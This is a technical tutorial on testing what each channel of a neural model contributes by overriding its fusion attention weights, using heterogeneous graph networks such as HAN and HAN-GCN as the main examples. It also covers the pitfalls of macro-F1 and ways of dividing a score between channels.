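# Forcing attention weights to test what each channel of a neural model contributes

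## Models that combine channels by attention weights

Many neural networks take in several kinds of information about the same object, process each kind separately, and then combine the results using learned weights. For example, a network that predicts a film's genre might form one description of the film from other films with the same actors, and another from films by the same director. If training ends with a weight of 0.9 on the actors and 0.1 on the director, one might conclude that the network relies mostly on the actors. Researchers often draw conclusions of this kind because they can read off the weights without extra computation.

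Forcing the attention weights is a way to test what each channel contributes. The tester takes a trained network and replaces its learned attention weights, either putting all the weight on one channel or spreading it equally over all of them. Everything else stays the same, and the tester measures how much the quality of the predictions changes. The usual measure is macro-F1, a classification score in which every class counts equally, however many examples it has. Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported such an experiment in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, using networks that classify films, research papers and researchers.

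### Encoders, fusion and the prediction head

A channel is one of several separately encoded streams of information that a model combines before it predicts. It could be one type of relation in a graph, one sensor on a patient's wrist, or the free text in a medical record that also holds laboratory values. Each channel $m$ has its own encoder, a sub-network that turns the channel's input into a vector $h^{(m)}$, known as an embedding. All the embeddings have the same length, so a fusion step can add them together:

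$$h = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \beta_m h^{(m)}, \qquad \beta_m \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} \beta_m = 1.$$

A prediction head, often only a layer or two, then turns the mixture $h$ into an output such as a probability for each genre. Jiang and colleagues describe a family of graph models using these same stages but leave the fusion step open, because some of the models combine their channels in more complex ways than a weighted sum. Forcing is simplest with a weighted sum because each channel has only one weight to override.

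Those numbers $\beta_m$ are the fusion attention. The model does not store them directly. It computes a score $w_m$ for each channel and passes the scores through a softmax:

$$\beta_m = \frac{\exp(w_m)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(w_k)}.$$

With two channels and scores of 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. A channel can therefore lose weight because another channel's score rose, even if its own did not change. The softmax also never returns exactly 0 or 1, so every channel in a trained model keeps some weight, even when one dominates.

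### The Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network

*Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known model of this type for graphs, called HAN. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and it is heterogeneous if its nodes or edges come in more than one type. One of the paper's examples is a graph from the film database IMDB, with 4,780 movies, 5,841 actors and 2,269 directors as nodes, and edges that join each movie to its actors and directors. The task is to classify the movies as action, comedy or drama, using the graph and the words of their plot descriptions.

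Movies in this graph connect only through people, not directly to each other. A meta-path specifies which kind of connection to follow, as a sequence of node and edge types. For example, movie-actor-movie links two films that share an actor, and movie-director-movie links two films by the same director. The actor path makes *The Terminator* a neighbour of *Terminator 2* through Arnold Schwarzenegger, while the director path makes it a neighbour of both *Terminator 2* and *Titanic* through James Cameron. A movie-year-movie path would link it to *Birdy* because both date from 1984. Each meta-path turns the mixed graph into a graph of movies alone, and each of these graphs is one channel. The designer picks the meta-paths beforehand. For IMDB, Wang and colleagues used the actor path and the director path.

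HAN's encoder works within one meta-path at a time, by what its designers call node-level attention. The model first multiplies each node's features by a trained matrix, which gives a projected vector $h'_j$ for node $j$. It then scores every neighbour $j$ of a movie $i$ from the projected features of the pair, and a softmax over the neighbours turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The movie counts as one of its own neighbours. Its embedding for meta-path $\Phi$ is the weighted sum of the neighbours' vectors, passed through a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

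$$z_i^{\Phi} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i^{\Phi}} \alpha_{ij}^{\Phi} h'_j\Big).$$

HAN runs eight copies of this calculation in parallel, each with its own trained parameters, and concatenates the results. If the task is to predict the genre of *The Terminator*, good node-level weights on the director path would be higher for *Terminator 2* than for *Titanic*.

The next stage is semantic-level attention, the name in this literature for fusion attention over meta-paths. For each meta-path $\Phi_p$, the model passes every node's embedding through one small trained layer, compares the result with a trained vector $q$ by a dot product, and averages over all the nodes $V$ in the set:

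$$w_{\Phi_p} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{i \in V} q^{\mathsf T} \tanh\big(W z_i^{\Phi_p} + b\big).$$

The softmax then converts the scores $w_{\Phi_p}$ into weights $\beta_{\Phi_p}$, and each node's final embedding is the weighted sum of its meta-path embeddings. All meta-paths share the matrix $W$, the offset $b$ and the vector $q$, so their scores are on a common scale.

Because HAN averages each meta-path's score over all nodes, a trained model has a single weight vector for the whole graph. On IMDB that vector has two entries that sum to one, so a single free number sets the mix of actor and director information for all 4,780 movies. Forcing the weights then means overwriting two numbers. Averaging also makes the weights harder to interpret, because a meta-path that determines the genre of a small group of films can still get a low weight if it scores poorly on the rest. Other designs avoid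 this. *FOCAL-Attention for Heterogeneous Multi-Label Prediction* (2026) describes a version that computes a separate set of meta-path weights for each target node.

Training adjusts all these parts together to reduce the classification error on the labelled nodes (300 movies in the IMDB case). The attention weights affect this error only through the final predictions, and the error has no term for how well they match a person's judgement of each channel's importance.

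### HAN-GCN

HAN has attention at two levels, which makes the upper-level weights harder to interpret. In an example from Wang and colleagues' data on computer science papers, one data-mining paper had co-author links to two other data-mining papers and to papers on databases and wireless communication. Its node-level weight was highest on itself, then on the two data-mining papers, and low on the others. The encoder had therefore already filtered the channel before the fusion weight was applied. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model can perform well through this kind of selection inside a channel even when the channel's own weight is low.

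They therefore also studied HAN-GCN, a variant that keeps the semantic-level attention but replaces the node-level attention with plain graph convolution. A graph convolutional network (GCN) also averages over neighbours, but the graph alone determines how much each neighbour counts. In the standard formula, given in a survey of attention-based graph networks by Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), neighbour $j$'s contribution to the sum for node $i$ is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of neighbours the two nodes have. A movie with many neighbours therefore counts for less in each of their sums. This factor does not depend on the nodes' features, so the model cannot learn to give *Terminator 2* more weight than *Titanic*.

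Jiang and colleagues regard HAN-GCN as the cleaner test because the model can favour one meta-path over another mainly through semantic-level attention. They gave HAN eight attention heads of 8 units each and HAN-GCN 64 units without heads, so both models produce embeddings of the same width. Semantic-level attention is still not fully isolated, because graph convolution has its own trained matrices, which can enlarge or shrink parts of an embedding before the model applies the fusion weight.

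### Reading a weight as importance

Forcing attention weights tests the claim that a large weight marks an important channel. Wang and colleagues wrote that a meta-path's weight can be interpreted as its contribution to the task, and that a higher weight obviously means a more important meta-path. They counted this among the model's advantages because users could check the weights to see which meta-paths contributed most. Teaching material now repeats this description. *A Bird's-Eye Tutorial of Graph Attention Architectures* (Dhole and Yang, 2022) introduces semantic-level attention as a way to learn the importance of different meta-paths, and the survey by Sun and colleagues uses nearly the same words. *HiSE* (2026), a paper on explaining the predictions of heterogeneous graph networks, still defines HAN's weight as one "reflecting the importance of the semantics" of a meta-path.

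The formula does not guarantee that a channel with a large weight is important. Each channel adds $\beta_m h^{(m)}$ to the mixture, and the encoder determines how large $h^{(m)}$ is. Suppose one channel has weight 0.8 and an embedding of length 1, while the other has weight 0.2 and an embedding of length 10. The first channel then contributes a vector of length 0.8 and the second a vector of length 2. The prediction head may also respond strongly to some directions in the embedding and hardly at all to others. A large weight could still go with an important channel in most trained models, but experiments are needed to find out.

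Whether a channel counts as important also depends on what "important" means. One sense is utility, which is how well the task can be done with the channel, measured against the true labels. Another is dependence, which is how much the trained model's predictions change when the channel is altered. A channel can have high utility but low dependence, for instance when a second channel carries the same information and the model uses that one instead.

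As evidence, Wang and colleagues measured how useful each meta-path was by itself on two of their three datasets. The first, from the bibliography DBLP, has 4,057 computer scientists to sort into four research areas, and three meta-paths, which link authors through a shared paper, conference or term. The second, from the ACM digital library, has 3,025 papers in three classes, and two meta-paths, which link papers through shared authors or shared subjects. For each meta-path, they grouped the nodes into clusters and compared the clusters with the true classes by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when the clusters carry no information about the classes and 1 when the two match perfectly. They then compared each meta-path's NMI with its attention weight in HAN.

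"Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network" reported a positive correlation between a path's attention weight and how well the path performed by itself. On DBLP, the conference path had the largest weight, and the paper described it as far more useful than the other two. On ACM, the author path had a larger weight than the subject path and performed slightly better by itself.

Five meta-paths across two datasets are too few to support much of a conclusion. ACM has only two, and a correlation over two points can only be +1 or −1 (unless there is a tie), so random weights would have agreed with the NMI half the time. The other dataset has three, so random weights would have ranked the best one first a third of the time. Random weights would therefore pick the top meta-path in both datasets about one time in six, and would order all the meta-paths correctly within both datasets one time in twelve.

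The DBLP result is also a weak test, because the labels are closely tied to one of the channels. Wang and colleagues assigned each author's research area from the conferences to which that author had submitted papers, and the conference path links authors who appear at the same conferences. The path comes close to encoding the labels, so almost any sensible weighting would have favoured it. Their comparison suggests that attention can find a dominant channel when one exists. It provides less evidence about channels that perform similarly, since ACM is the only such case, and none about IMDB, which they left out. IMDB was the hardest of the three datasets. The full model's clusters reached an NMI of only 0.11 there, against 0.62 on ACM and 0.79 on DBLP. They also trained a version of HAN with equal weights on all meta-paths, which usually scored a little lower. That result bears on whether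 learned weighting helps at all, but much less on whether any particular weight fairly measures its channel.

Models outside graph learning also combine channels by attention weights, and the weights are also read as measures of how much each channel contributes. *Predicting Individual Differences in Lipreading From Eye-Tracking and Pupillometry* (Kumar, Malik and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates how well a person lip-reads. It has separate encoders for the person's gaze, for pupil and viewing statistics, and for the regions of the screen the person looked at, and it adds the three embeddings with softmax weights that it recomputes for every trial. In sleep medicine, *NAPS* (Dei Rossi, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) combines recordings of brain activity, eye movement and muscle tone using a score much like HAN's, recomputed for each 30 seconds of the night, and describes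 the weights as "a transparent measure of the model's reliance on specific channels and modalities". *BioSync* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli, 2026) tested this kind of interpretation in a model that combines heart, brain, activity and speech features from wearable devices. The attention weights stayed close to uniform, and their rank correlation with the effect of removing each type of data ranged from −0.32 to +0.32. This result does not transfer directly to a weighted sum like HAN's, because BioSync lets its channels attend to one another and runs a linear model alongside, and much of its evaluation used synthetic data.

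## Putting all weight on one channel, or equal weight on each

The most direct way to find out what a fusion weight does is to change it and run the trained model again. Let $b = (b_1, \dots, b_M)$ be any set of non-negative weights that sum to one. With $b$ in place of the learned weights $\beta$, the fusion step computes

$$h(b) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m h^{(m)},$$

and the prediction head turns $h(b)$ into a prediction as before. Write $S(b)$ for the resulting score on the test data. The learned setting is $b = \beta$. A single-channel setting uses the one-hot vector $e_m$, which has 1 in position $m$ and 0 everywhere else, so there are $M$ such settings. The uniform setting uses $u = (1/M, \dots, 1/M)$. The encoders, the head, the data and the labels are the same in all of them.

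Jiang and colleagues studied graphs with two meta-paths each, which gives four settings: the learned weights, all the weight on one meta-path, all the weight on the other, and an even mixture they call "Balanced". They do not specify whether they overrode the weights of trained models or trained a new model for each setting. The procedure below is for an already trained model.

### The procedure

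1. Train the model in the usual way, choose a checkpoint using the validation data, and freeze every parameter.
2. Switch off dropout and any other random step. Run the model on the test data and record its fusion weights, predictions and score.
3. Replace the output of the fusion softmax with the weights just recorded, and run the model again. The predictions should match those from step 2.
4. For each channel $m$ in turn, replace the softmax output with $e_m$, run the model and record the score.
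5. Replace the softmax output with $u$, run the model and record the score.
6. Enter the $M + 2$ scores as one row of a table: learned, $M$ single-channel, uniform.
7. Repeat from step 1 with other random seeds. Within each row, subtract the learned score from each forced score, and then average these differences over the rows.

The override goes after the softmax because overwriting the scores $w_m$ can only approximate weights of 0 and 1. With two channels, a score gap of 3 gives the lower-scoring channel a weight of about 0.05, while a gap of 20 gives it about $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

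Forcing the weights takes little compute on a model like HAN. The fusion weights do not affect the encoders, so the tester can compute the channel embeddings once, store them, and repeat only the weighted sum and the head. This shortcut fails when a model fuses its channels more than once. The graph network in *Revisiting Heterophily For Graph Neural Networks* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2022) mixes three channels in every layer, so forcing the weights in one layer changes what the next layer's encoders receive. In such a model, the tester has to say which layers' weights are forced.

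### Why forcing is an intervention

Suppose someone trains a film classifier twenty times and finds that the runs with a high actor weight also classify films best. This comparison is observational, so it doesn't show that the high weight caused the better scores. Each run starts from different random parameters, so the runs also end with different encoders and heads, and any of these differences could have raised both the weight and the score.

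Forcing changes only the attention weights and keeps the encoders and the head fixed, so any difference in score within one row of the table comes from the attention weights. The forced weights don't depend on the input or on the weighting learned in training. In HAN, this means the parameters that compute the semantic-level weights no longer affect the output.

The causal conclusion applies only to how one trained model responds to a change in its fusion weights. Another model trained on the same data could respond differently.

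### What each setting tests

Putting all the weight on one channel tests whether that channel is enough for the trained head to do the task. If the score hardly falls when the actor path gets all the weight, the model can do the task nearly as well without the director path. The actor path may still be unnecessary, because the director path may carry the same information and also be enough by itself. In that case, both single-channel scores will be close to the score with the learned weights.

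A low single-channel score is harder to interpret. The channel may contain too little information, or the head, which was trained on mixtures of channel embeddings, may perform badly when given only one.

Giving every channel equal weight tests whether choosing weights helps at all. Researchers in several fields have made this comparison, mostly by training a second model with equal weights. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) applied it to text classifiers that weight the words of a document. On three of the classification tasks, learned attention brought little or no improvement over uniform weights. The paper then dropped its two news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found a gap of no more than 1 to 2% for a recurrent text classifier, but cautioned that a network without learned attention may solve the task differently.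 A small gap between two separately trained networks therefore does not show that the weights have no effect in the one with learned attention.

On graphs, the nearest comparison is the equal-weight version of HAN. Wang and colleagues reported macro-F1 on three datasets, each with four amounts of labelled data. The learned weights scored higher in ten of the twelve cases, by 0.2 to 2.8 points, and lower in two, by 0.5 and 0.9. Comparing learned weights only with equal weights can miss cases where a single channel does better than attention over all of them. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network with Multi-view Representation Learning* (2021) found on DBLP that an encoder using only the conference path outperformed a version of the model that combined all three meta-paths by attention.

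A small response to uniform weights can also have a trivial cause, which is that the learned weights were nearly uniform already. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-MetaFormer Is What You Need for Small-Data Brain Decoding*, describe a clear case. They studied two models that classify brain recordings by attending over three or seven groups of signal features. Holding the weights uniform in training and evaluation changed the mean score by at most 0.36 points out of 100. They also measured the entropy of the learned weights as a share of its maximum:

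$$\bar H(\beta) = -\frac{1}{\log M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \beta_m \log \beta_m .$$

This equals 1 for uniform weights and 0 for a one-hot vector. It was above 0.998 for both models on all three datasets, so the intervention had hardly changed the weights. The weights were nearly uniform partly because both models' attention scores always lie between 0 and 1, so after the softmax no weight can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times another. The researchers retrained the models with settings that allowed sharper attention and found no consistent gain, so the near-uniform weights were probably not hurting performance much.

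It therefore helps to print $\bar H(\beta)$ next to the scores. For two channels, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47, and making them uniform changes them substantially. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.99, so making them uniform should have little effect on the scores, whatever the channels contain.

### Equal weights are not equal contributions

The uniform setting gives the channels equal weights, but they may still contribute very different amounts. For example, two channels might have embeddings $h^{(1)} = (4, 0)$ and $h^{(2)} = (0, 1)$, with trained weights $\beta = (0.2, 0.8)$.

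| Setting | Weights | Channel 1 adds | Channel 2 adds | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Channel 1 only | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Channel 2 only | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Uniform | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |

In the learned setting, both channels add a vector of length 0.8 because the unequal weights cancel the difference in scale. The uniform setting removes that correction, so channel 1 contributes four times as much as channel 2. A lower score may result only from losing the correction, so it is not evidence that the model relies more on channel 2.

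The same problem has come up in research on language models. Earlier work found that the language model BERT puts very large weights on the markers that separate sentences, although changing those weights does not affect its predictions of missing words. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) suggests that this is because the markers' vectors are very short.

Direction matters as well as length. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine weight, length and direction in one number. In the notation used here, channel $m$ has the contribution weight

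$$c_m = \beta_m \, \frac{\lVert h^{(m)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} \cos\big(h, h^{(m)}\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the channel's embedding points the same way as the mixture and −1 if it points the opposite way. These numbers always sum to one. In the example, the learned setting gives 0.5 and 0.5, while the uniform setting gives 0.94 and 0.06. That is more lopsided than the four-to-one ratio of lengths, because the mixture itself now points mostly along channel 1. A contribution weight can also be negative. If $h^{(2)}$ were $(-1, 0)$, equal weights would produce the mixture $(1.5, 0)$, with contribution weights of 1.33 and −0.33, since channel 2 cancels part of what channel 1 adds.

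Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four language models, where each vector in the sum belongs to a token (a word or piece of a word). They removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, followed by attention weight multiplied by vector length, then raw attention weights. These sums have many more terms than a fusion over two or three channels, but the geometry is the same.

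Scale affects the single-channel settings too. Moving channel $m$ from weight $\beta_m$ to weight 1 multiplies its contribution by $1/\beta_m$, which is 5 for channel 1 and 1.25 for channel 2. A channel with a learned weight of 0.05 would reach the head at twenty times its usual size. Wang and colleagues write HAN's classifier as a matrix multiplied by the final embedding, with no offset, so enlarging the whole embedding multiplies all the class scores by the same factor and leaves the predicted class unchanged. If the head has an offset or a further nonlinear layer, the predicted class could change. The uniform setting could change it even with HAN's classifier, because it changes the channels' sizes relative to each other.

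### Normalising the channel outputs

One remedy is to put the embeddings on a common scale before fusing them. Dividing each embedding by its own length does this, but in a trained model it also changes the fused embedding that the learned weights produce. With the embeddings above, those weights would produce $(0.2, 0.8)$ instead of $(0.8, 0.8)$, so the baseline would no longer be the model under test. Dividing by length also discards whatever information the lengths carried, such as how strong the evidence for a film's genre is.

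A gentler version divides each channel by a single constant. Let $s_m$ be the average length of channel $m$'s embeddings over the training examples. The mixture can then be written as

$$h = \kappa \sum_{m=1}^{M} \gamma_m \frac{h^{(m)}}{s_m}, \qquad \kappa = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \beta_k s_k, \qquad \gamma_m = \frac{\beta_m s_m}{\kappa}.$$

The model is unchanged, but $\gamma$ now describes the mixture in units of average contribution. If the two vectors in the example have typical lengths for their channels, $\kappa$ is 1.6 and $\gamma$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Forcing $\gamma$ to be uniform leaves the mixture at $(0.8, 0.8)$, so the score does not change, whereas forcing $\beta$ to be uniform changed the mixture to $(2, 0.5)$. So the two versions can give opposite results for the same model. Forcing $\beta$ tests the numbers that people read as importance, while forcing $\gamma$ tests whether the model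 gains from unequal contributions. Anyone reporting a uniform setting should state whether they applied it to $\beta$ or $\gamma$.

Designers can also build normalisation into the model. *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (2026) describes a model that scores combinations of several data types and uses learned gates to adjust each type's embedding. It rescales the embeddings to unit length after gating, so a gate mainly changes an embedding's direction and cannot alter the score just by changing its length. In a plain weighted sum, vectors must be normalised before they are weighted, because rescaling a vector to unit length afterwards would cancel any positive weight.

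Some channels can still matter more than others after normalisation. In the example, channel 2 has no effect at any scale if the head uses only the first coordinate.

### More than two channels

With two channels, putting all the weight on one is the same as leaving out the other. From three channels on, these are separate tests. The leave-one-out setting for channel $m$ gives it weight 0 and divides the other weights by what remains:

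$$b_m = 0, \qquad b_k = \frac{\beta_k}{1 - \beta_m} \quad \text{for } k \ne m.$$

Leaving out the first channel and rescaling the rest changes learned weights of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ to $(0, 0.67, 0.33)$. Rescaling keeps the total at one, unlike simply zeroing the channel's weight, but it also more than triples the other two weights. Leave-one-out settings test whether the model needs a channel, while single-channel settings test whether that channel is enough on its own. If two of three channels are duplicates, the model scores well with either one alone and loses little when either is left out.

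Testing channels in pairs adds information when channels work only in combination. For example, if a class depends on whether two signals agree, their channels can each score poorly alone but well together. The tester can give each channel in a pair a weight of one half or rescale the two learned weights. Rescaling stays closer to the trained model, while equal weights make pairs easier to compare.

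The number of possible settings grows quickly with the number of channels, $M$. The basic test has $M + 2$ settings, leave-one-out adds $M$, and the pairs add $M(M-1)/2$. Testing every non-empty subset takes $2^M - 1$ settings, which is 7 for three channels, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. *LAMP* (2024) compared 26 combinations of five meta-paths, which is the number of subsets with at least two members. No combination was best for every model, and in one case adding a meta-path to the best combination lowered the score. *Long-range Meta-path Search on Large-scale Heterogeneous Graphs* (2023) notes that the number of meta-paths, and so of possible channels, grows exponentially with their maximum length.

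That paper also suggests that a full search is often unnecessary. On DBLP, it tested each short meta-path by itself and also removed each one in turn, and found that a few meta-paths accounted for most of the effect on performance. Performance dropped severely without the path from authors through papers to venues. On ACM, performance improved after some meta-paths were removed. *Automatic Meta-Path Discovery for Effective Graph-Based Recommendation* (2021) ran a similar check on a set of meta-paths chosen by its search method, and both removing a path and adding one made the recommendations worse. These experiments changed which meta-paths the model used and did not override its fusion weights. They still show why a tester with many channels might start with the single-channel and leave-one-out settings and try pairs only for channels that look promising.

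If a tester tries 31 subsets, the best score will look good partly by chance, so the tester should choose the subset on the validation data and report its score on the test data.

### Weights that change with each input

Average weights can be misleading in models that, unlike HAN, compute new weights for each input. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) describes a model that classifies recorded remarks from their text, sound and video. No channel's average weight exceeded 0.53 in any of nine configurations. But for one cheerful greeting, plainly worded but spoken in a warm tone, the model gave sound a weight of about 0.9.

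Uniform weights change two things at once in a model of this kind. They stop the weights from adapting to each input, and they also remove any general preference for one channel. The dataset-average weight vector $\bar\beta$, which is the mean of the learned weights over all inputs, separates the two effects:

$$S(\beta) - S(u) = \big[S(\beta) - S(\bar\beta)\big] + \big[S(\bar\beta) - S(u)\big].$$

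The first bracket is the gain from adapting the weights to each input, and the second is the gain from the general preference. In HAN, $\bar\beta$ equals $\beta$, so the first bracket is zero and this control adds no information.

*Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (2026) applies this control to 30 trained models that outline regions in prostate scans. It replaces each scan's weights with the mean over the training set and records how much the score changes. It also reports how much the weights vary from scan to scan, which is useful because replacing weights that barely vary can have little effect.

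The choice of constant weights can determine the conclusion. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights inside pretrained language models with fixed ones and trained a small classifier on top of each version. On the task of finding names in text, one model scored 0.92 with its own attention, 0.89 with weights averaged over many texts, 0.77 with weights that fell off with distance, and 0.55 when each word attended only to itself. A tester who had tried only the 0.55 version would have concluded that the model depended heavily on adapting its attention to each text. Across six models and six tasks, the averaged weights lowered scores by an average of 8%.

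### Checking the override

Step 3 of the procedure, which puts the learned weights back through the override, checks for programming errors. If the override changes nothing else, the predictions will match the original ones up to rounding. A mismatch points to an error such as active dropout, channels in the wrong order, or an override that misses one of several fusion layers. Comparing individual predictions is safer than comparing only the scores, since different predictions can produce the same score. If the model has per-input weights, each input has to get its own recorded weights back.

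A further control is to shuffle the weights, which keeps the learned values but assigns them to the wrong channels. Shuffling changes only which channel gets the most weight, whereas uniform weights also change how concentrated the weights are. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) compared learned, shuffled and uniform attention in text classifiers, averaging F1 over five runs. On a dataset of diabetes records, every change to the weights reduced F1 to 0, because very few words identified the positive class. The paper left that dataset out of its results. It also found that some changes to the training method made the classifiers much more sensitive to altered weights while their normal scores stayed about the same, so a model's normal score is a poor guide to how it will respond to forcing.

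If all inputs share one weight vector, the tester can try every order of its weights, which for three channels means five besides the learned one. With two channels, the only other order is the swap, such as from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$, which is so close to a single-channel setting that it adds little. If the model computes weights per input, the tester can also give each input the weight vector of a different input. This keeps each channel's average weight and spread, and removes only the match between weights and inputs.

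## Macro-F1 and the scores computed from it

The conclusions drawn from forcing attention weights depend partly on the measure used to score the model. Accuracy can hide what happens to rare classes, so testers often use macro-F1 instead. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, examined 42 papers about classification contests in language processing and found that macro-F1 was the most common measure.

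### Precision, recall and F1

For a class $i$, let $TP_i$ be the number of nodes that the model correctly assigns to the class, $FP_i$ the number it wrongly assigns to it, and $FN_i$ the number of the class's own nodes that it assigns elsewhere. Precision $P_i$ is the share of the nodes assigned to the class that belong there. Recall $R_i$ is the share of the class's nodes that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

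$$P_i = \frac{TP_i}{TP_i + FP_i}, \qquad R_i = \frac{TP_i}{TP_i + FN_i}, \qquad F1_i = \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i} = \frac{2\,TP_i}{2\,TP_i + FP_i + FN_i}.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a precision of 1 with a recall of 0.1 gives an F1 of only 0.18. Macro-F1 is the plain average of $F1_i$ over the classes. Micro-F1 is a single F1 computed from the counts summed over all classes. When every node has exactly one class, each error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro-F1 equals accuracy.

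Suppose a test set has 100 nodes in classes of 80, 10 and 10, and the model classifies all of them correctly with its learned attention weights. Only one channel carries information about the third class. Forcing that channel's weight to zero makes the model assign all 10 nodes of the third class to the first.

| Class | Nodes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80/90 = 0.889 | 1 | 0.941 |
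| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | undefined (no predictions) | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy and micro-F1 fall from 1 to 0.90, while macro-F1 falls to $(0.941 + 1 + 0)/3 \approx 0.647$. The gap widens as the class becomes rarer. If the first class had 980 nodes, misclassifying the same ten nodes would lower micro-F1 only to 0.99, but macro-F1 would still fall to 0.665. A channel that helps only with one rare class can therefore look almost useless in micro-F1.

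Macro-F1 doesn't show which class changed, so the tester should also report F1 for each class. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 100 cases in which the three classes have F1 scores of 0.308, 0.927 and 0.833. A reader who saw only the macro-F1 of 0.689 and the micro-F1 of 0.870 would not expect one class to score 0.308.

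Per-class F1 can still mislead about which class lost correct predictions. Suppose the forced setting had instead made the model assign ten nodes of the first class to the second. Accuracy would again be 0.90, but macro-F1 would be 0.867, from class scores of 0.933, 0.667 and 1. The second class has the largest drop, although the model still classifies all of its nodes correctly, because the ten misclassified nodes halve its precision. Per-class recall, which Opitz recommends reporting when there are few classes, falls only in the first class.

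### Two formulas with one name

Some papers instead compute macro-F1 by averaging precision and recall separately over the classes, then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. The survey *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro-F1 this way. In the example with the lost third class, the two versions give nearly the same score (0.647 and 0.648).

The two formulas for macro-F1 can also give very different scores. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the harmonic mean of the class-averaged precision and recall is never lower than the average of the F1 scores and can exceed it by up to 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier gets all 100 cases in class a right but assigns 10,000 of the 10,100 cases in class b to class a. Both classes have an F1 of 0.02, so the average F1 is also 0.02. But class a has perfect recall and class b has perfect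 precision, so precision and recall both average 0.505, and their harmonic mean is 0.505.

An unfamiliar mixture in a forced setting can push many predictions towards one class, an error that the second formula penalises only lightly. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, adding a bias towards one class raised the second formula's score from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowered the average of F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.48, so the sign of a macro-F1 response could depend on the formula. Opitz and Burst recommend the average of F1 scores, which is what macro-F1 means here, and ask researchers to state which version they use. Only 23.8% of the contest papers that Opitz examined gave a formula.

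Forcing can also leave a class without any predictions, as in the table above. The precision for that class is then zero divided by zero, which Opitz and Burst set to 0. A script that instead dropped the class from the average would report a macro-F1 of 0.971, even though the model never predicted that class.

### Three differences between the settings

The macro-F1 response to a forced setting $b$ is $S(b) - S(\beta)$, where $S$ is now macro-F1. Three differences between settings answer more specific questions:

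$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gain from choosing weights} &= S(\beta) - S(u),\\
\text{gain from mixing} &= S(\beta) - \max_m S(e_m),\\
\text{complementarity} &= S(u) - \max_m S(e_m).
\end{aligned}$$

The gain from mixing is the sum of the other two, so a table with all three contains only two independent results.

In an invented example, channel 1 alone scores 0.80, channel 2 alone 0.50, the uniform setting 0.84 and the learned setting 0.82. The gain from mixing is 0.02, the sum of a complementarity of 0.04 and a gain from choosing weights of −0.02. The total is positive because the model benefits from having both channels, even though its learned weights are worse than equal ones. Jiang and colleagues observed a negative gain from choosing weights in one of their models on IMDB.

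Positive complementarity does not prove that the channels carry different information. Two noisy versions of the same information can score better together because their errors partly average out, and a head trained on mixtures may do badly with only one channel. Complementarity can also be negative when the channels do complement each other. If a weak channel helps at a weight of 0.1 but hurts at 0.5, the uniform setting will score below the best single channel.

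### Dividing the score between two channels

The three differences don't say how much of the score each channel deserves credit for. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide it. The tester imagines adding the channels one at a time, notes how much each raises the score, and averages over every order of adding them. Two channels have only two orders. With $v_0$ for the score with no channel, $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the single-channel scores and $v_{12}$ for the score with both, the shares are

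$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(v_1 - v_0) + (v_{12} - v_2)\big], \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(v_2 - v_0) + (v_{12} - v_1)\big].$$

This example reuses the invented scores, with the uniform setting as $v_{12}$ and a baseline of 0.17. Channel 1 adds 0.63 if it comes first and 0.34 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.485. Channel 2 adds 0.33 if first and 0.04 if second, so its share is 0.185. The two shares add up to 0.67, the whole rise from 0.17 to 0.84.

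Subtracting one formula from the other gives $\phi_1 - \phi_2 = v_1 - v_2$. With two channels, the Shapley split therefore puts them in the same order as their single-channel scores, with the same difference between them, and adds only a way to divide the total. With three or more channels, it also depends on how well each channel does in every combination, which the basic forced settings do not cover.

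The baseline has to come from outside the method because softmax weights always sum to one, so no choice of them represents a model without channels. The Shapley-style explainers that Jiang and colleagues applied within a meta-path don't have this problem, because they remove edges and can remove all of them. Passing a zero vector to HAN's prediction head wouldn't give a useful baseline either. The classifier has no offset, so every class would get the same score and the prediction would depend on how the software breaks ties.

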